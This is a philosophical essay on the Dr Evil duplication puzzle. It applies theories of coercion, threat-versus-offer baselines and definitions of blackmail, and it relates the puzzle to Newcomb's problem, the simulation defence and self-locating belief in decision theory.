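Most recent work on coercion starts from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion*, Nozick thinks that someone coerces you out of an act if he aims to stop you from doing it, credibly tells you that he will attach a consequence that makes it less attractive, and succeeds partly because you want to avoid that consequence. The PDF aims to stop Dr Evil from refusing, but it will do nothing to him if he refuses. It will do something terrible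 to Dup if Dup refuses, but Dup's refusal wouldn't harm the PDF. Each man therefore fits only part of the definition, and on a strict reading the PDF coerces neither of them, even if both surrender out of fear.

Other accounts give clearer verdicts, but they disagree. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, groups Nozick with those who identify coercion with the pressure that threats put on a person's will. Anderson himself looks at the coercer's power to constrain what the other person can do. By that standard, the PDF coerces Dup, who is in its lab, but not Dr Evil, who is out of its reach. Kiener, in *Coercion*, contrasts this with Joel Feinberg's view that coercion depends on how harmful a person considers his alternatives and how much pressure he feels. Dr Evil and Dup feel exactly the same pressure, so on Feinberg's view the PDF coerces both or neither.

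### What would have happened otherwise?

A threat and an offer can have the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "Your money or your life", which is robbery if a man in an alley says it, but might be a life-saving offer from a pharmaceutical company. To tell them apart, philosophers usually compare the proposal with a baseline, which *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes as the target's situation before the demand.

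*Coercive Offers* discusses a test of this kind that Steiner proposed in 1975, which compares how you end up with how you would have fared if nobody had approached you. An offer leaves you better off if you accept and no worse off if you decline. A threat leaves you worse off even if you comply, and worse still if you don't. A "throffer" mixes the two, leaving you better off if you comply and worse off if you refuse. *Coercive Offers* disputes the details, pointing out that a proposal can be an offer even if you would do better to decline it.

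For the original, the PDF's message is a bad offer of this kind. Without it, he would have carried out his plan and gained *g*. He still gains *g* if he refuses, but if he gives in, he loses *g* and gets nothing in return.

Steiner's test runs into trouble with Dup, because without the PDF's scheme he would never have existed. If it makes no sense to say that someone is better or worse off than if he had never existed, the test gives no answer. If it does make sense, the answer depends on what his life is like:

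- If Dup's life is worth living when the PDF treats him well but not when it tortures him, the message is a throffer.
- If even a well-treated life in the lab is worse than no life, the message is a threat.
- If his life would be worth living even with the torture, he is better off than if he had never existed, whatever he does. The message then fits none of Steiner's patterns.

The last result is hard to accept, because a torturer's threat against a man should still count as a threat even if the torturer created him.

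Perhaps we should compare torture with Dup's situation in the lab without the message. A teaching handout, *Coercion* (2026), describes Harry Frankfurt's "subtraction baseline", which he proposed as an alternative to Nozick's "normal and expected course of events". Frankfurt observed that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but is only making them a poorer offer. His baseline is the situation without whatever the proposer adds, so we have to decide how much of what the PDF did to remove. If we remove only the message, Dup is sitting undisturbed in a replica of the battlestation, and torture would be much worse than that, so the message is a threat, but if we remove everything the PDF did, we remove Dup as well.

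Nozick's best-known example suggests another baseline, which is what morality requires. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning says that he won't do so tomorrow if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because he shouldn't be beating the slave at all. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers. Similarly, if the PDF routinely tortured everyone in its lab, its message to Dup would be an offer by the usual standard and a threat by the moral one. Dup would surely prefer the moral baseline, so the message would count as a threat under Nozick's rule.

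Alan Wertheimer, whose book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the current standard, also uses a moral baseline. In his view, a proposal is a threat if the proposer says he will make the recipient worse off than the recipient *ought* to be. This works for Dup if we ask what the PDF owes him now that he exists. We can't compare his situation with a world in which the PDF behaved perfectly, because the PDF probably ought not to have made him, and then he wouldn't exist in that world either. The PDF owes it to him at least not to torture him, so the message is a threat to him.

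But a moral baseline gives the original Dr Evil no grounds for complaint. He has no right to destroy the Earth, so the PDF wrongs nobody by demanding that he stop. The demand resembles a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot", which Kiener uses as an example of a legitimate threat. The PDF's scheme is wrong because of how it treats Dup, who would be tortured for refusing.

### Threats and offers with the same stakes

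Dr Evil's expected-value calculation includes only *t*, the gap between how a copy fares if he gives in and if he refuses. It doesn't include a baseline. The PDF can create the same gap in different ways. In this table, zero is the value to a copy of being in the lab undisturbed.

| What the PDF tells a copy | If he gives in | If he refuses | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Surrender or we will torture you" | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
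| "Surrender and we will reward you" | +1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| "We will reward you if you surrender and hurt you if you don't" | +500 | −500 | 1,000 |

With one copy and *g* at 100, refusing is worth 450 less than giving in, whichever message the PDF sends, so a selfish causal reasoner surrenders in all three cases. A rule against paying blackmailers is supposed to make him refuse the threat of torture but leave him free to accept the reward. To follow it, he needs to know the baseline that separates a harm from a benefit, as well as how much worse refusing is than giving in.

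The distinction between threats and offers is useful in ordinary life, because people want to discourage threats and encourage good offers, and someone who turned down every inducement could never take a job. But before the copying, a selfish Dr Evil had as much reason to fear the reward as the torture. Either might make the man on the moon give up his plan, and only a copy would ever receive the reward. So he wanted a rule against being moved by *anything* that happens to copies.

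That rule is much broader than a rule against paying blackmailers, and the usual case for refusing blackmail doesn't support it. A copy who turned down the reward would be giving up something good to protect another man's plan rather than resisting a threat.

### A definition from an online debate

The forum post *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* suggests that blackmail may not be a basic concept of decision theory. The word may only label situations that provoke a useful kind of disapproval, as “rudeness” does. In the discussion that followed, a participant proposed defining blackmail by three conditions: someone has harmed you relative to the default, you can now do something better or worse for them, and in the short term you would prefer to do what is better for them.

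| Condition | Is it true of a copy? | Is it true of the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has harmed you relative to the default | Only if the default includes your existence | No, apart from the worry |
| You can do something better or worse for them | No | Yes |
| You would prefer to do what is better for them | Yes | Only because he doesn't know who he is |

Neither man clearly meets all three conditions. But suppose we treat the original and the copies as making one joint choice, as a policy-level theorist does. The PDF then cares very much what they choose, and if they add up everyone's gains and losses, they prefer to surrender when *nt* is greater than *g*. A policy-level theorist who counts everyone therefore has more reason to call the threat blackmail than a causal reasoner does, because a causal reasoner considers what his act would do in each position separately. The joint choosers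 must still decide whether the PDF harmed the copies by creating them in a dangerous situation, or whether there is no default to compare this with.

The participant who proposed the definition tried to explain "default" in terms of norms. You are trying to get other people to avoid a certain kind of act because they know you would punish it. That works only if they can recognize that kind of act, and you may be able to establish such a norm against terrorism but not against blackmail, or the reverse. There is no established norm about duplicating people, so this explanation doesn't tell Dr Evil what the default is.

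If we instead define blackmail by the threatener's motive, we still need a baseline for what Dup's life would otherwise have been like. On this definition the PDF seems to be a blackmailer because, like the car seller with his green paint, it has no reason to do harm except to get its way. But an employer also pays wages only to get someone to work, and would rather keep the money. To count the PDF but not the employer as a blackmailer, we have to say that torture makes its target worse off than he would otherwise have been, and that wages make a worker better off.

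Another participant in the debate thought the word "blackmail" could be left out. In this view, refusing a demand is a good policy if being known to refuse would improve how others treat you by enough to outweigh the losses from refusing, and people can judge that without defining blackmail. Some countries paid Somali pirates and the United States fought them, and neither choice follows from the definition. This approach seems best for Dr Evil too. He can ask whether knowing he would refuse would deter the PDF, and whose losses to count if it didn't, without first deciding whether the PDF is a blackmailer.

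### Can anyone with enough copies control him?

Even if the threat isn't blackmail, it may seem foolish to be vulnerable to it. If Dr Evil responds to the number of copies, the PDF could demand his money, his passwords or a public apology as well as his surrender. With enough copies, it would only need to threaten each of them with a pinprick. A rival with more copies could then make him do the opposite, as in the brain race. His behaviour would depend on who could make the most copies, and it seems natural to think a rational person shouldn't be so easy to control.

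But hostages give a kidnapper the same kind of power, because anyone who wants something is open to pressure from people who control whether he gets it. A father will do more to save ten of his children than to save one, so a kidnapper who holds ten can demand more from him. We don't conclude that the father is wrong to care about his children, or that he should care no more about ten than about one.

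The comparison is imperfect because a kidnapper has to seize people who already exist and whom the father already loves, while the PDF creates its victims and can use them against a man who loves nobody. This makes the PDF's method easier to repeat, but its victims are just as real. If everyone refuses, the PDF tortures every copy, and each copy could have spared himself by giving in. A person who ignored the number of copies to avoid manipulation would usually be a copy, and would be tortured as a result.

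Making more copies lets the PDF threaten each one with less harm, but it doesn't reduce the total harm the PDF must threaten. Under equal credence, a selfish causal reasoner gives in only when that total, *nt*, is greater than *g*, what the original would lose by complying. If the threat succeeds, the PDF has to make and maintain the copies but doesn't have to inflict any of the harm.

Manipulation usually relies on deceiving someone or exploiting a weakness, and the victim usually resents it when he learns the truth. The PDF tells Dr Evil nothing false. Suppose the original and a thousand copies all surrender, and each then learns which he is. The copies will be relieved that they surrendered, and only the original will feel that the PDF tricked him. His complaint has some force, because he is the man the PDF set out to influence. But until they learn who they are, each has only a 1 in 1,001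 chance of being the original.

### Newcomb's problem and the simulation defence

Some philosophers and computer scientists welcome the same doubt about who one is when it leads to a better result. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in an opaque box only if it expects the person to take that box alone. A causal decision theorist normally takes both boxes and so leaves with only the $1,000 from the other box.

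The simulation defence gives her a causal reason to take one box, because she may be the predictor's simulation, whose choice determines whether the predictor fills the box. Cooper and colleagues trace this defence to several writers, including Scott Aaronson.

Someone who accepts this argument can't simply dismiss the PDF's message. In both cases, the agent knows or suspects that someone else is in exactly her state, and so becomes less confident that she is the original. If she accepts that she may well be the simulation when believing so is worth half a million dollars, but insists that she is obviously the original when doubt would make her give up a plan, she is believing what she wants to be true.

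Dr Evil also has stronger grounds for doubt than the agent in Newcomb's problem. The PDF has truthfully told him that a copy of him exists and is having the same experiences, whereas she isn't told how the predictor works. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with the prediction even if the predictor runs no simulation, since the prediction will match her choice exactly. They extend the idea to a bank robber called Dorothea, whose twin sister Theodora reasons much as she does and will decide on two occasions whether to testify against her. With one assumption about how the sisters' choices are related, Dorothea can treat Theodora as running three simulations of her on each occasion. She then has a credence of 6/7 that she is one of the simulations. Anyone who accepts this argument has little reason to deny that Dr Evil should think he might be Dup.

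But agents with the same beliefs can choose differently if they want different things. The next table compares three causal reasoners who each have 50% credence that they are the copy or simulation. For the PDF's threat, *g* is 100 and *t* is 1,000. The simulation in Newcomb's problem gets no money and stops soon after choosing.

| What the agent cares about | Value of taking one box instead of two | Value of refusing the PDF instead of giving in |
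|---|---|---|
| Only the original's fortunes, even if the agent is a copy | +$499,500 | +50 |
| Only the agent's own fortunes | −$500 | −450 |
| Both | +$499,500 | −450 |

An agent who cares only about the original can take one box and refuse the PDF without contradicting himself. As a simulation, he would be glad to win a million for the original, and as a copy, he would accept torture because it wouldn't hurt the original. An entirely selfish agent takes both boxes, since as a simulation he would gain nothing by filling someone else's box, but he gives in to the PDF. The consistency argument therefore works against people who care about both themselves and the original. They take one box because they might be the simulation, and they would mind being tortured even if they were copies, so they have to give in unless they doubt the PDF's word or think the torture too mild to matter.

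The simulation defence can also commit people to a particular way of counting copies. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent in 0.15% of cases, and otherwise tosses a fair coin to decide whether to fill the box. A policy of taking one box then raises the chance of getting the million by 0.15 percentage points, which is worth $1,500. The policy costs $1,000, for a net gain of $500. Under self-sampling, the agent's credence that she is a simulation is 0.075%, and taking one box looks worse by about $249. Under self-indication, her credence is almost 0.15%, and taking one box looks better by about $499.

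This reflects a general result by Piccione and Rubinstein, which Cooper and colleagues build on. When other parts of the situation depend on the agent only through exact copies of her, causal decision theory with self-indication always permits the best policy. A causal reasoner who wants to do well in Newcomb's problem therefore has a reason to prefer self-indication. But it is also the rule that makes a selfish man most vulnerable to a PDF that may be bluffing. The result doesn't show that surrendering is his best policy, because in the model the agent and her copies all value the outcome the same way.

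Critics of the simulation defence think it gives the wrong reason for taking one box. It doesn't help a selfish agent, as the table shows, or the selfish twins who must each cooperate or defect. Each twin gets an extra $1,000 by defecting whichever twin she is, so doubt about her identity makes no difference. The defence also doesn't obviously apply to a predictor who works from the agent's genes or from watching similar people. Cooper and colleagues themselves find that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will always make causal decision theory allow the best policy if a tiny change in the agent's policy can abruptly change the prediction.

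The critics also doubt that worrying about being a simulation is what persuades people to take one box in Newcomb's game. Suppose you play many times with toy money, and the opaque box is full whenever you take it alone and empty whenever you take both. When you then play for real money, you will expect a million from taking one box and a thousand from taking both, without needing to wonder whether you are a simulation.

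Someone who takes one box for that reason can consistently refuse the PDF, because he never relied on doubt about who he was. But he can't settle Dr Evil's problem in the same way, by watching repeated trials. He would see that originals who refuse always keep their plans and that the PDF always tortures copies who refuse. To know which record applies to him, he still has to ask how likely he is to be the copy.
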